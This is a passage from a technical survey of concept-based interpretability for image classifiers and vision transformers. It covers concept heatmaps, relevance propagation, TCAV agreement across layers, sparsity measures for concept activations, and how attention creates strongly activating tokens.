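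Each concept gets a heatmap in its own colour, shown beside the training crops that activate the concept most. For the class "chain saw", the concepts seem to be the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. These concepts all come from one layer. To split a concept into sub-concepts, Fel and colleagues take the 10% of crops that activate it most and factorise their activations at an earlier layer. When people were asked whether a crop fitted the sub-concept or its parent better, they chose the sub-concept about three times in four.

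*CE-FAM* (Kuroki and Yamasaki, 2025) combines channels from several layers and gets the concept names from CLIP. For ResNet-50, it averages each channel at the end of each of the four stages, which gives 3,840 numbers. It trains a small side network to turn these numbers into CLIP's vector for the same photograph. As in CLIP itself, it then compares this output with CLIP's vector for a phrase to get a concept score. Finally, it draws one heatmap for each stage, weighting each channel by its effect on the score.

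To choose among the four, Kuroki and Yamasaki take the 20 channels that matter most for the concept at each stage, replace them one by one with the stage's average value, and see where the concept's score drops most. They repeat the replacement while measuring a class's probability to find the concept's contribution to that class. For the predicted class, CE-FAM's contributions are therefore more directly relevant to confidence than Visual-TCAV's attributions, which concern a logit.

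The heatmaps are often inaccurate. Kuroki and Yamasaki scored them against hand-drawn regions from Broden, on a scale where 0 is a random map and 1 a perfect one. With the stage chosen automatically, only 15% of maps scored above 0.5. Two older methods that use a single channel for each concept did worse, at 10% and 5%. On ImageNet photographs, where the concepts were the classes themselves, the share rose to 74%. Because the side network learns to imitate CLIP, a map shows which of ResNet-50's channels help to predict CLIP's vector. The classifier may not use those channels in the same way.

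### Links between layers

Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) calculates how a concept at one layer contributes to a concept at the next, which none of these heatmaps shows. It works backwards from the output, starting with the logit of one class and dividing it among the channels of the layer below in proportion to what each one added. Each channel's share is called its relevance. If a dog logit of 4 is the sum of 3 from a fur channel, 2 from an ear channel and −1 from a wheel channel, those three numbers are the channels' relevances.

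CRP then keeps only the chosen concept. For fur, it keeps the 3 and sets the other two to zero. If the fur channel got 6 from a channel for fine lines and 3 from a channel for brown, its relevance divides in the same ratio, 2 and 1. Continuing down to the pixels gives a heatmap of the evidence for "dog" that passed through "fur", and recording the shares gives a graph of concepts across layers. Kuroki and Yamasaki point out that it can be hard to tell what each concept in such a picture means. The usual version treats each channel as a concept, so polysemantic channels are a problem. Relevance also only divides up a sum. If the fine lines disappeared, the logit would not necessarily fall by 2, because the layers in between are not linear.

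Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024), in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, draw a graph for a whole class from 50 of its images. They divide the images into regions with similar activations at the last layer, then subdivide those regions at earlier layers. They run each region through the network again with the rest of the image blanked out, and cluster the resulting activations. Each cluster is a concept and becomes a node of the graph.

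The links come from an extension of TCAV. To weight the link between an earlier concept and a later one, Kowal and colleagues nudge the earlier layer's activations towards the earlier concept and check whether the later layer's activations move closer to the centre of the later concept. The weight is the share of the later concept's regions where this happens, so 30 regions out of 40 gives a weight of 0.75. As with TCAV scores, a tiny movement counts as much as a large one, so a dark line in the graph means the link is consistent, but not necessarily strong.

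Graphs that included every layer had up to about 20 concepts at 30–40% of the network's depth and about two at the last layer, typically the object and its background. A four-layer graph took 15 minutes to compute on average, and a graph of all layers took 36 hours.

To explain one photograph, Kowal and colleagues divide it into regions and find the concept nearest to each region in the graphs of two competing classes. They did this for a tricycle that ResNet-50 had labelled "rickshaw". The wheel and handlebars were closer to tricycle concepts, but the folding hood and the background were closer to rickshaw concepts from the second of the four layers onwards. This is a plausible account of where the mistake began, but closeness to a rickshaw concept doesn't prove that a region caused the label, and Kowal and colleagues say only that the hood and background may have caused the error.

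More recent graphs follow smaller details. In *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026), a patch of red in a mostly grey picture of a house finch leads to "bird chest" at a higher layer and then to the correct class. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) traces broad blue tones through three layers to the blue patterns on decorative objects. These are selected examples, and a full graph can be too large to read. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026) instead draws a single heatmap from a minimal set of concepts sufficient to preserve the predicted label, though such a set may not preserve the confidence.

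### An astronaut and an indigo bunting

ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of an astronaut "shovel", and *CRAFT* shows its own explanation of that prediction beside an ordinary heatmap. The heatmap marks the regions that mattered but doesn't show why they would suggest a shovel. *CRAFT* marks the "dirt" and the "ski pants" in separate colours, so a viewer can see which region stood for which concept. Fel and colleagues suggest that the network had probably never seen a spacesuit's trousers in training.

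The method somewhat favours this explanation. *CRAFT* built its concepts from images that the network had labelled "shovel", so it could describe the astronaut only by what appears in those images. If part of the spacesuit had been evidence for "space shuttle", *CRAFT* might have had no concept for it. ImageNet also has no astronaut class, so the photograph is closer to an unfamiliar image than to an ordinary mistake. The two heatmaps do not show whether different trousers would change the label, and they could look the same at a confidence of 30% or 95%.

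Kuroki and Yamasaki examined an indigo bunting, a blue bird, that ResNet-50 had labelled "goldfinch". They calculated how much various animal attributes contributed to the probability of the correct class. "Yellow", which is typical of goldfinches, had a large negative contribution, meaning that the probability of "indigo bunting" rose when they replaced the channels for yellow. When they covered the parts of the photograph where the yellow heatmap was active, the network gave the correct label.

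The covering test is stronger evidence than *CRAFT*'s picture, because covering patches of the photograph changed the label. But covering a patch removes its shape and texture as well as its colour, so the test shows that something in those patches was responsible but can't show that it was the yellow. CE-FAM is also weakest on colours. With the stage chosen automatically, its colour maps for ResNet-50 passed the 0.5 mark 4% of the time, compared with 30% for objects. Kuroki and Yamasaki acknowledge that contributions are hard to validate because there is no ground truth for them.

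### The active patch may not be the cause

Self-attention in a vision transformer moves information between patches, so a heatmap can mislead a viewer who assumes that a concept comes from the place where it is active. Suppose that a layer adds 5 units of a latent to each token, multiplied by the share of the token's attention that goes to a patch of spilled pills. If that share is 80% for a floor token and 30% for the pills' own token, the latent's activation is 4 on the floor and 1.5 on the pills. The heatmap is brightest on the floor, even though covering the pills would remove the latent everywhere.

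Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, found a case much like this in CLIP's image encoder. A latent they called "Despair" was most active on a patch of background floor. Their method, CaFE, traces a latent's activation back through the network and scores each input patch by how much it contributed. They call the map of these scores the latent's effective receptive field. For "Despair", the map highlighted the spilled pills, and the latent was active only when the picture also contained a frowning face.

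To test the method more widely, Han and colleagues started with a blank image and inserted patches of the original one at a time, measuring how quickly the latent's activation came back. They inserted the patches either in order of the latent's activation or in order of their CaFE scores. The CaFE order restored the activation faster across the layers, and it helped a little even for latents whose active patches were in the expected place. Computing the scores with a backward-relevance method from the same family as CRP worked better than three alternatives, including plain gradients.

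A mostly blank image is unlike any of the encoder's training images, so the test may not measure exactly what happens in a normal photograph. But both orders used the same blank background, so it is hard to see why the background alone would favour CaFE so consistently.

Han and colleagues also checked by hand how often the active patches and the effective receptive field disagreed, using the first 100 latents at each layer. Before layer 9, they disagreed for only a few latents, all of which were active only on the class token. The number peaked at layer 22, at about 14 out of 100. If those 100 were a random sample, the true share could be from about 9% to 22%, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that their judgements were subjective. The bright patch is therefore a reasonable guide to the source for most latents, but it is least reliable in the late layers, which hold the most abstract concepts.

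Convolutional networks have the same problem to some extent. According to Kowal and colleagues, a position in ResNet-50's first stage can depend on a square of the photograph 43 pixels wide. By the last stage, the square is 435 pixels wide, which is larger than the 224-pixel image. The value of a bright cell in a 7 × 7 concept map could therefore, in principle, depend on something in the opposite corner of the image.

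The difficulty is clearest for the class token, which belongs to no patch, so its latents can't be placed on a heatmap. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) uses gradients to find the patch latents that are both active and influential for a given class-token latent. It then changes the patch tokens along the combined direction of those patch latents and reconstructs an image from the result to show what the class-token latent responds to. Like CaFE, this explains why a latent is active, but it takes a separate test to determine whether the latent affects the label or the confidence.

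## Can activations at different layers be compared?

In the invented grid for the dog photograph, "fur" rose from 0.40 after block 3 to 0.91 after block 13. These two scores may not measure the same quantity. After averaging over spatial positions, ResNet-50 has 256 numbers at block 3 and 1,024 at block 13, so the dot product of the two fur vectors is undefined. The activations also differ in typical size, and the fur vectors were trained separately, so they may have picked up different properties. A vision transformer keeps the same number of dimensions across layers, but it can still have the other two problems.

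### Putting the columns on one scale

The length of a concept vector can be close to meaningless. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained linear classifiers for 148 concepts at a late block of ResNet-50, using 50 images with the concept and 50 without. Every classifier separated its training images perfectly. When that happens, a longer vector always fits the labels slightly better unless training penalises large weights, so the length depends on when training stops. *Probing the Probes* therefore divides each vector by its length and keeps only the direction.

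The size of the activations still varies between layers. Cosine similarity removes this effect by also dividing by the length of the activation vector. Another approach is to compare the photograph with a reference set, say 1,000 ordinary photographs run through the same layer. The z-score is the photograph's dot product minus the reference mean, divided by the reference standard deviation. The percentile is the share of reference photographs with a lower dot product. Multiplying all of a layer's activations by ten changes neither, because the dot products, their mean and their standard deviation all grow by the same factor.

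These choices can change which layer looks strongest. Suppose that both fur vectors have length 1 and the dog photograph gives these values:

| | After block 7 | After block 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of activation vector | 40 | 15 |
| Dot product with fur vector | 12 | 6 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Reference mean | 8 | 5 |
| Reference standard deviation | 2 | 2 |
| z-score | 2.0 | 0.5 |

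The dot product and z-score are higher after block 7, while the cosine is higher after block 16. All three are correct. The activations point more towards fur after block 16, but they do so for most photographs, so this one is unusual only after block 7. If the reference scores follow a bell curve, this photograph is at about the 98th percentile after block 7 and the 69th after block 16.

The z-score or percentile seems the better choice for explaining a single prediction, since a viewer usually wants to know what is unusual about this photograph. But both depend on the reference set, so a dog's fur would look ordinary at both layers in a set of 1,000 dog photographs. A z-score of 3 may also be rarer at one layer than at another, because the tail of high activations tends to grow with depth. Percentiles avoid that problem, but they give 100 to everything above the highest reference photograph.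 Rescaling also can't fix a bad concept vector, since even a random direction will give some photographs a z-score of 2.

### Can two layers have the same concept vector?

Nicolson and colleagues ask whether vectors at two layers could be equivalent. Let f be the part of the network that turns the earlier layer's activations, a, into the later layer's. A vector u at the earlier layer and a vector v at the later one are consistent if, for every image, adding u to the earlier activations has the same effect as adding v to the later ones, so that f(a + u) = f(a) + v.

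Even a single ReLU can prevent a vector u at one layer from corresponding to one fixed vector at a later layer. Suppose that u adds 2 to one channel just before the ReLU. If the channel was at 3, the output rises from 3 to 5. If it was at −1, the output rises from 0 to 1, and if it was at −5, the output stays at 0. The output changes by 2, 1 or 0 depending on where the channel started, so no fixed vector added after the ReLU has the same effect as u in all three cases.

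The general proof assumes that f is smooth. Since v must be the same for every image, differentiating f(a + u) − f(a) = v gives f′(a + u) = f′(a), so the slope of f must repeat whenever the activations shift by u. Integrating shows that f must be a linear function plus a part that repeats with period u. A linear step meets this condition, but a network is not linear between most layers, and there is no reason to expect it to contain a repeating part whose period matches a concept vector.

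The proof covers every possible activation, so Nicolson and colleagues also tested the activations that real images produce. For "striped" in ResNet-50, they moved each layer's activations in the concept's direction, by about 1% of their average length, and measured the distance between f(a + u) and f(a) + v. Ordinary concept vectors gave a smaller distance than vectors trained on random images, so the layers' versions of "striped" have something in common. But the distance did not reach zero, even when they optimised v to minimise it.

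This requirement is stricter than necessary for reading a grid. In the ReLU example, a photograph at 3 still ranks above one at −1 after the ReLU, even though no consistent v exists. Two layers could rank photographs by stripes in the same order and still fail the test. So the result rules out treating a row as one quantity, but a viewer can still ask at each layer whether the photograph is stripier than most.

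A more practical problem is that the concept itself may change between layers. Nicolson and colleagues started from an image of random noise and adjusted it to increase the dot product of its activations with a concept vector. With "car" vectors from earlier layers of ResNet-50, the images contained many box-like shapes but nothing recognisable as a car. With vectors from later layers, whole sections of cars appeared. These images are only qualitative evidence, but they suggest that an early "car" cell could show a high activation for a stack of crates.

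### Disagreement about importance

The same problem affects TCAV scores, the share of a class's images for which moving the activations towards a concept raises the class's logit. In ResNet-50, the linear classifiers for stripes were more than 96% accurate at every layer that Nicolson and colleagues tested. But the scores at one of the last blocks indicated that stripes support "tiger" and "leopard", while those at earlier layers showed no clear effect. In a small network trained on artificial images of coloured shapes, crosses seemed to support the class "solid red squares" at one layer and to count against it at the next.

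Such contradictions are in the minority. Nicolson and colleagues measured agreement between layers as |2q − 1|, where q is the share of layers whose TCAV score is above the level for random vectors. Agreement is 1 if all layers fall on the same side of that level, and 0.5 if six out of eight do. It averaged 0.87 for 96 concept-class pairs over eight convolutional layers of ResNet-50, compared with about 0.27 if a coin toss decided each layer's side. However, 14% of the pairs scored 0.5 or lower.

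Some of the disagreement could be noise from the random images used in training. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) proves that the variance of a concept vector is roughly inversely proportional to the number of random images, and confirms this on several networks. For a given number of images, the amount of noise depends on the layer, so two columns trained in the same way can have different margins of error.

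The variance of TCAV scores, however, often stops falling as N grows. The scores count only the sign of each image's sensitivity, and a sensitivity close to zero can change sign with the slightest change in the vector. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend averaging over several runs instead of increasing N. Nicolson and colleagues had done this with 30 vectors for each concept and layer, and the layers still disagreed, so sampling noise probably does not fully explain the disagreement.

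### Making the layers agree

He, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *GCAV*, treat the differences between layers as a defect to correct. Their method learns one global vector for each concept in three stages:

1. A separate encoder for each layer compresses that layer's concept vector to a common length, 4,096 numbers for GoogLeNet.
2. Another network brings the compressed vectors for the same concept closer together and pushes them away from vectors trained on random images.
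3. A final network combines them into the global vector. Decoders then turn this back into one vector per layer, which replaces the original.

In the third stage, the loss is three times the variance of the TCAV scores between layers, plus a penalty for moving away from the original vectors' directions. For the class "zebra" in GoogLeNet, the TCAV scores changed as follows:

| Concept | Mean before | Mean after | Standard deviation before | Standard deviation after |
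|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped | 0.783 | 0.699 | 0.185 | 0.042 |
| Zigzagged | 0.647 | 0.503 | 0.232 | 0.027 |
| Dotted | 0.463 | 0.373 | 0.218 | 0.019 |

The smaller standard deviations don't show that the layers really agree, because the training directly penalized variance across layers. When this penalty had the same weight as the penalty for moving away from the original vectors, instead of three times as much, the standard deviation for stripes was 0.172, barely below the original. When the penalty for moving away was removed, the scores collapsed to about 0.5 at every layer, so the layers agreed but the scores carried no information.

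Some evidence suggests that GCAV also removes noise. One layer of GoogLeNet had given stripes, zigzags and dots uniformly high scores for "zebra", which seems to reflect a quirk of that layer more than the concepts' relevance to zebras. He and colleagues also altered the example images for "dotted" so that, at one layer, their activations resembled those for stripes. The ordinary TCAV score at that layer jumped from 0.52 to 0.96, while the GCAV score rose only from 0.38 to 0.49. Pooling the layers limits the effect of one bad vector, but it would also tend to hide a concept that matters at only one layer, and the loss does not distinguish that case from noise.

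### Why the last layer treats every image alike

At the penultimate layer, just before the final linear layer, a concept's sensitivity is the same for every photograph. The logit of class k is z_k = w_k · a + b_k, where a is the layer's activations and w_k is the class's row of weights. Moving the activations a small distance ε in the concept's direction v increases the logit by ε(w_k · v). Dividing by ε gives the sensitivity, S = w_k · v, which doesn't depend on a.

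In the earlier three-channel example, the dog logit's sensitivity to fur is 4 for the dog photograph and would also be 4 for a photograph of a teapot. Because the sensitivity S = w_k · v is the same for every photograph, the TCAV score is 1 if S is positive and 0 otherwise. The concept activation, a · v, still differs between photographs. With a ReLU between the layer and the logit, S would vary too, because moving the activations along v would have no effect through channels that stayed at zero.

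This holds for logits but not for confidence. The dog probability changes at the rate p_dog × (S_dog − Σ p_j S_j), where the sum runs over all the classes, so the rate depends on the image's probabilities. The grass vector has a sensitivity of 0 for dog, 1 for wolf and 0 for cat. For the dog photograph, with probabilities of 0.84 for dog, 0.11 for wolf and 0.04 for cat, adding the grass vector lowers the confidence at a rate of about 0.1 per unit. For a photograph with probabilities of 0.98 for dog and 0.01 for wolf, the rate is only 0.01.

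Nicolson and colleagues leave such layers out of their TCAV tests, but Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026) use them in *E-TCAV*. They propose using the penultimate layer's score in place of the scores at the last few layers, because one dot product takes much less computation than running the network on every image. To check this, they measure the agreement between two layers as 1 minus the average absolute difference between their TCAV scores. If two concepts score 0.9 and 0.6 at one layer and 1 and 0 at the other, the differences are 0.1 and 0.6, which average 0.35, so the agreement is 0.65.

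Agreement with the penultimate layer was mostly above 0.75 across their image data sets and networks. It was much lower for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where they tested the concept of stripes on several animal classes. They trained the concept vectors in two ways. One used a support vector machine (SVM), a common linear classifier. The other used SignalCAV, which here amounts to subtracting the average activations of the random images from those of the concept's images.

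| ResNet-50 block | Agreement, SignalCAV | Agreement, SVM |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.000 | 0.950 |
| 15 | 0.662 | 0.932 |
| 14 | 0.631 | 0.795 |
| 13 | 0.352 | 0.540 |
| 12 | 0.244 | 0.443 |

The perfect score at block 16 is not very informative, because only averaging and the linear layer come after that block, and both are linear. The difference between two means is the same whether it is taken before or after averaging, so SignalCAV has to return the same TCAV score at block 16 and the penultimate layer if it uses the same images. The low scores are more informative. When the penultimate score is 0 or 1, a layer with a neutral score of 0.5 has an agreement of 0.5, so block 12's agreement of 0.244 means that it tended to point the opposite way.

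These results also help show whether forcing layers to agree removes noise or information. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, SignalCAV's scores varied less between runs than the SVM's, with an average standard deviation of 0.047 compared with 0.134. If noise caused the layers to disagree, they should have agreed more under the steadier method, but they agreed less at every block before the last. Aslam and colleagues suggest that SignalCAV may find worse vectors on ImageNet. That is possible, but it would be a consistent error, which averaging more runs would not remove. It is safer to show each layer's score with its variation between runs and leave the disagreement visible.

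### What a simple classifier can detect at each depth

*Concept-Based Mechanistic Interpretability Using Structured Knowledge Graphs* describes BAGEL, a tool that puts concept activations from different layers on a common scale by using logistic regressions to turn them into probabilities. In the early layers of a VGG network trained on cats and dogs, BAGEL detected a mixture of concepts, many barely relevant to the class "cat". The middle layers began to give the relevant concepts higher probabilities, and the last layer typically raised these further and lowered the rest. In general, the tool detected colours and textures mainly in early layers and object parts in deeper ones.

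That order is plausible but doesn't always hold. In the network that Nicolson and colleagues trained on coloured shapes, linear classifiers recognised colours easily at every layer. In ResNet-50, accuracy tended to rise with depth for most of the concepts the researchers tried.

A concept's probability can also rise because the concept is correlated with another one in the data. BAGEL's experiment used a deliberately biased set of white dogs and black cats. Once a layer separates dogs from cats, a classifier can predict "white" from "dog", even if the layer retains little information about colour.

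Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues show how heavily concept classifiers can rely on such shortcuts. They trained an ordinary classifier for a concept such as "horse" and collected 50 images without a horse that it wrongly accepted. They then trained a second classifier to separate these false alarms from other images without horses. Although the second classifier was trained without any images labelled as horses, classifiers of this kind were right 74% of the time on average across 148 concepts, compared with 81% for the ordinary ones and 50% for guessing. The average cosine similarity between the two classifiers' vectors was 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between "sink" and "toilet". Much of what the ordinary classifiers detected was probably the concept's usual surroundings.

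The experiment covered only one block, so it doesn't show whether the share of the activation due to the concept's surroundings grows with depth. Running the same control at every layer would help show whether deeper layers represent the concept more clearly or its surroundings more clearly.

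## What separates a concentrated pattern from a diffuse one?

Concept activations can look concentrated, with a few strong entries, or diffuse, with many weaker ones. To test whether either pattern goes with high confidence, researchers need a numerical measure of concentration. They first have to decide what the activation is spread over, because the activations for one image can be concentrated in one sense and diffuse in another.

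### Concepts, patches and layers

In this invented example, two photographs are each divided into four patches, and all activations come from a single layer. The first photograph is a close-up of a dog. Fur has an activation of 2 in every patch, for a total of 8, while the totals for collar, ear and grass are 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The second is a street scene. Wheel, window, sign and tree each have an activation of 2.5 in a different patch and 0 in the other three.

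In the close-up, fur has most of the activation, so the pattern is concentrated across concepts, but fur's activation is spread evenly across patches. In the street scene, the activation is spread evenly across four concepts, each concentrated on one patch.

A concept can also be active at one layer or at many. In the invented grid for the dog photograph, green was easy to detect at all four layers, while the floppy ear was detectable mainly at the last two. Measuring this spread requires a scale that the layers share, such as percentiles or probabilities.

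### Three measures of spread

The usual measures first divide each activation by the total, which gives shares p₁, p₂ and so on that add up to 1. For the close-up, the shares are 0.8, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05.

The top-k share is the sum of the k largest shares. It is easy to understand, but someone has to choose k, and it ignores how the remaining shares are distributed.

Entropy, H = −Σ p_i log p_i, uses every concept's share, p_i. The formula is the same as for predictive entropy, with concepts in place of classes. If n concepts have equal shares, H is log n, so exp(H) is n. In general, exp(H) is an effective number of concepts, meaning the number of equally active concepts that would have the same entropy.

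The participation ratio, 1/Σp_i², also equals n when n concepts have equal shares. Squaring gives small shares very little weight, so this measure depends mostly on the strongest concepts.

| | Close-up (8, 1, 0.5, 0.5) | Street (2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 share | 80% | 25% |
| Top-2 share | 90% | 50% |
| Entropy | 0.71 | 1.39 |
| Effective number | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Participation ratio | 1.5 | 4.0 |

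All of these measures rank the close-up as more concentrated, but they can give different estimates of how much a pattern has changed. If the close-up also had 100 very weak concepts, each with an activation of 0.02, they would add 2 to the total of 10. The effective number would triple from 2.0 to 6.1, while the participation ratio would rise only from 1.5 to 2.2. Whether the pattern has become diffuse depends on whether those weak activations are real or noise, and neither formula can determine that.

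*Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (2008) checked common measures against six properties one might want. Only the Gini index, better known as a measure of income inequality, had all six. The Hoyer measure also has all six if the number of concepts is fixed. With N concepts and a participation ratio R, the Hoyer measure is (√N − √R)/(√N − 1), so it ranks images in exactly the reverse order of the participation ratio. The participation ratio is therefore a reasonable default for comparing images described with the same dictionary.

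The Gini index is awkward for large dictionaries because it counts inactive concepts. With four concepts, it is 0.575 for the close-up and 0 for the street. In a sparse autoencoder with 6,144 latents, the same two patterns would score 0.9997 and 0.9993. Adding inactive latents doesn't change the effective number or the participation ratio.

Shares leave out the total amount of activation. In the invented grid, the floppy ear had values of 0.12, 0.31, 0.80 and 0.93, which give an effective number of 3.2 layers. The wheel had values of 0.08, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01, which give nearly the same number, 3.1, although the wheel was practically absent. The total is therefore worth reporting beside any measure of spread.

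Shares also don't reflect position. A floppy ear that was strongest in the first two layers would score the same 3.2 as one strongest in the last two. Four bright patches have the same effective number whether they form a solid block or are scattered over the photograph.

### Negative scores and fixed limits

These measures don't work directly on negative scores, which dot products with concept vectors often give. If three concepts score 3, 1 and −2, the total is 2 and the shares are 1.5, 0.5 and −1. The logarithm of −1 isn't a real number, so the entropy is undefined.

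One solution is to set negative scores to zero, which gives shares of 0.75 and 0.25 and an effective number of 1.8. Another is to use absolute values, which gives an effective number of 2.7. The first method measures how many concepts are present, while the second measures how many concept directions the activations move along or against. The first is more natural for questions about which concepts are present, as long as a score of zero means that the concept is absent.

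A top-k autoencoder that applies a ReLU after selecting k scores can have fewer than k active latents. The autoencoder in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) keeps the encoder's k largest scores, while the one in *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) keeps the k scores with the largest absolute values. If the scores are 3, 1, −2 and 0.5, and k is 2, the first rule keeps 3 and 1, while the second keeps 3 and −2. A ReLU then sets the −2 to zero, so the second rule leaves only one latent active.

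The effective number can't exceed k either, but it can vary below that limit. If k is 32, one image may have nearly all its activation in two latents, while another may divide it among all 32. The limit applies separately to each vector the autoencoder encodes. If it encodes an image's 196 patch tokens one at a time, each token can have up to 32 active latents, and these can differ between tokens, so the image as a whole can have many more than 32.

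*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) relaxes the limit by applying it to a whole batch during training. The method keeps the n × k largest activations in a batch of n inputs, so some inputs have more than k active latents and others have fewer. After training, it uses a fixed threshold instead, so an image's code doesn't depend on the other images in the batch. The number of active latents then carries some information about the image.

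### Changing the dictionary changes the answer

A different dictionary might describe the same close-up with two fur latents instead of one, each with half the original latent's activation, giving the pattern (4, 4, 1, 0.5, 0.5). The effective number would rise from 2.0 to 3.5 and the participation ratio from 1.5 to 3.0, even though the network and its activations are the same.

Splitting a concept with share p into m equal parts multiplies the effective number by m^p, so splitting the dominant concept has the largest effect. If the dictionary had three fur latents, the close-up's effective number would be 4.9. The street scene contains no fur, so its number would stay at 4.0, and the close-up would become the more diffuse of the two.

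*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) defines feature splitting as a broad latent in a small autoencoder being replaced by several narrower ones in a larger one. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives an example from language models, in which a latent for punctuation splits into separate latents for commas, periods and question marks.

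The narrower latents may divide an image's patches between them. If one fur latent covers two patches of the close-up and a second covers the other two, the totals are again 4 and 4. The image now looks more diffuse across concepts, while each fur latent looks more concentrated across patches.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes two other effects that can distort the measures. In absorption, a latent fails to activate on some examples of its own concept, typically because a more specific latent activates instead. For instance, a fur latent might be inactive on a dalmatian's coat, which would leave a gap in the fur latent's heatmap. In hedging, a dictionary with too few latents merges concepts that tend to appear together, which makes a pattern look more concentrated than it is.

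Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, found that ordinary sparse autoencoders tend to split an object in a photograph across several latents, each with gaps in its coverage. They attribute this partly to the training loss, which treats every patch separately. Rearranging an image's patches, along with their codes, doesn't change the loss, so the loss doesn't favour a latent that covers a whole region over one that covers scattered pieces. But neighbouring patches do have related activations in DINOv2, the vision transformer they studied. A patch's neighbours predicted its activations better than the same number of patches chosen at random from the same image.

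The proposed alternative, Spatial-SAE, splits each patch's code into two parts. It estimates the first part from the neighbouring patches and uses the second for whatever remains, such as edges and small objects. The loss penalises differences between neighbouring patches in the first part.

To compare the autoencoders, Mencattini and colleagues used photographs in which people had labelled every region. For each object class, they found the latent that best matched the object's patches and computed that latent's F1 score. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of the latent's active patches that belong to the object, and recall R is the share of the object's patches where the latent is active. They then divided this score by the F1 of a linear classifier trained on the labels. With the spatial loss, the result rose from 57.5% to 65.4% for top-k autoencoders, and it also rose for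 the three other types they tried.

Spatial-SAE reconstructed the activations less well, especially their fine detail. Its loss also directly rewards smooth maps, and the regions people draw are smooth, so the better match to those regions doesn't prove that the smoother latents are closer to what the network represents. But DINOv2's weights were frozen throughout, so some of the holes in an ordinary autoencoder's heatmap must depend on the loss used to train the autoencoder.

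Anyone comparing the spread of two images should at least use the same dictionary for both, and ideally check that a dictionary of another size gives the same ranking.

### Most of an object's patches may not stand out

Heatmaps can also be patchy without a sparse autoencoder. Goldberg, Kim and colleagues examined how a concept's activation varies across the tokens that contain it in *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025, revised 2026). For images, they used CLIP's image encoder and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, a language model that also accepts pictures. One of their data sets contained 5,000 photographs from COCO, in which people have outlined objects such as cars, chairs and pizzas.

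The researchers computed the dot product of each token with a concept vector at six depths in CLIP and nine in Llama. In-concept tokens were those inside the concept's outlines. Out-of-concept tokens came only from photographs without the concept, because self-attention can carry information about a dog into the background tokens of a dog photograph.

In the early layers, in-concept and out-of-concept tokens had almost the same distribution of activations, with the in-concept tokens shifted slightly upwards. Deeper in the network, a minority of in-concept tokens separated from the out-of-concept tokens, while most still overlapped with them. Goldberg and colleagues counted a token as standing out if its activation exceeded that of 98% of out-of-concept tokens. The share of in-concept tokens that stood out rose mainly in the early and middle layers and often levelled off after that. Even in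 the late layers, many of the tokens that people had labelled with the concept did not meet this threshold.

DebugML, a website where the group summarises the study, shows examples of this in photographs. In one photograph of an animal with no person present, the heatmaps for "animal" and "person" highlight the same patches. In others that contain a car, many of the car's patches barely activate the concept "car".

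Photographs with a concept often had at least one token that stood out, however. The group calls the tokens in this upper tail SuperActivators.

### How attention widens the gaps

Goldberg and colleagues explain the upper tail with a simplified model of self-attention. Suppose that token i has concept activation s_i, and that its attention to token j depends only on how active the concept is in both. One layer then changes its activation to

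s_i′ = s_i + λ Σ_j α_ij s_j, where α_ij = exp(γ s_i s_j) / Σ_k exp(γ s_i s_k).

The weights α_ij add up to 1 for each token, so the sum is a weighted average of all the activations. The parameter γ sets how strongly attention favours active tokens, and λ sets how much of the average the layer adds. A token with zero activation attends to all tokens equally, while a highly active token attends mostly to other highly active tokens and so receives a larger addition.

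They prove that one layer multiplies the gap between any two tokens' activations by 1 + λγV, where V is the attention-weighted variance of the activations, averaged over the range between the two tokens. Since V is positive unless all the activations are equal, every gap grows. If most tokens have low activations and a few have high ones, V is larger near the high end, so the gaps there grow fastest.

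The effect shows up with just ten tokens. Suppose that eight start at 0, one at 1 and one at 2, and that the same step, with γ = 0.5 and λ = 1, is applied three times:

| Step | Eight low tokens | Second highest | Highest | Second highest ÷ highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 1.57 | 2.97 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 1.12 | 3.21 | 5.48 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 4.72 | 8.59 | 10.95 | 0.79 |

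In the first step, the gap between the two highest tokens grows by 39% and the gap below it by 27%. By the third step, the top gap grows by only 4% and the lower one by 85%. Both high tokens now attend almost entirely to the highest one, so they receive almost the same addition. If this continued, the ratios between active tokens would approach 1. Goldberg and colleagues argue that real transformers have too few layers to reach that point, so they remain in the stage where the top has separated from the rest.

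The gap can widen while the pattern becomes less concentrated by the earlier measures. In the first step, the effective number of active tokens rises from 1.9 to 6.0 because the eight low tokens are no longer at zero. Comparing tokens with a reference distribution, as Goldberg and colleagues do, describes the tail better than dividing each token by the total.

Real attention also depends on things other than one concept. When the model includes these influences as noise, a gap is sure to grow only if it is already a substantial part of the whole range. The theory also doesn't explain where the first slight skew comes from, since attention here only amplifies an existing difference.

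Goldberg and colleagues searched trained models for attention heads that favour tokens with a concept and also add to that concept's activation. (A head is one of several attention calculations that run side by side in a layer.) They compared the results with 5,000 random directions. Every concept had at least one such head in each model, with a median of six.

They then removed heads from a layer, starting with those most closely aligned with the concept, and measured the gap between the top 5% of tokens and the middle of the distribution. In 80 of 83 combinations of concept and model, removing heads in this order narrowed the gap more than removing them in random order. The three exceptions were "appliance", "electronic" and "TV" in CLIP. This is good evidence that these heads help create the gap, at least within the layers tested. It doesn't show that the strongest tokens affect the model's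 final output.

### Detecting a concept from its strongest token

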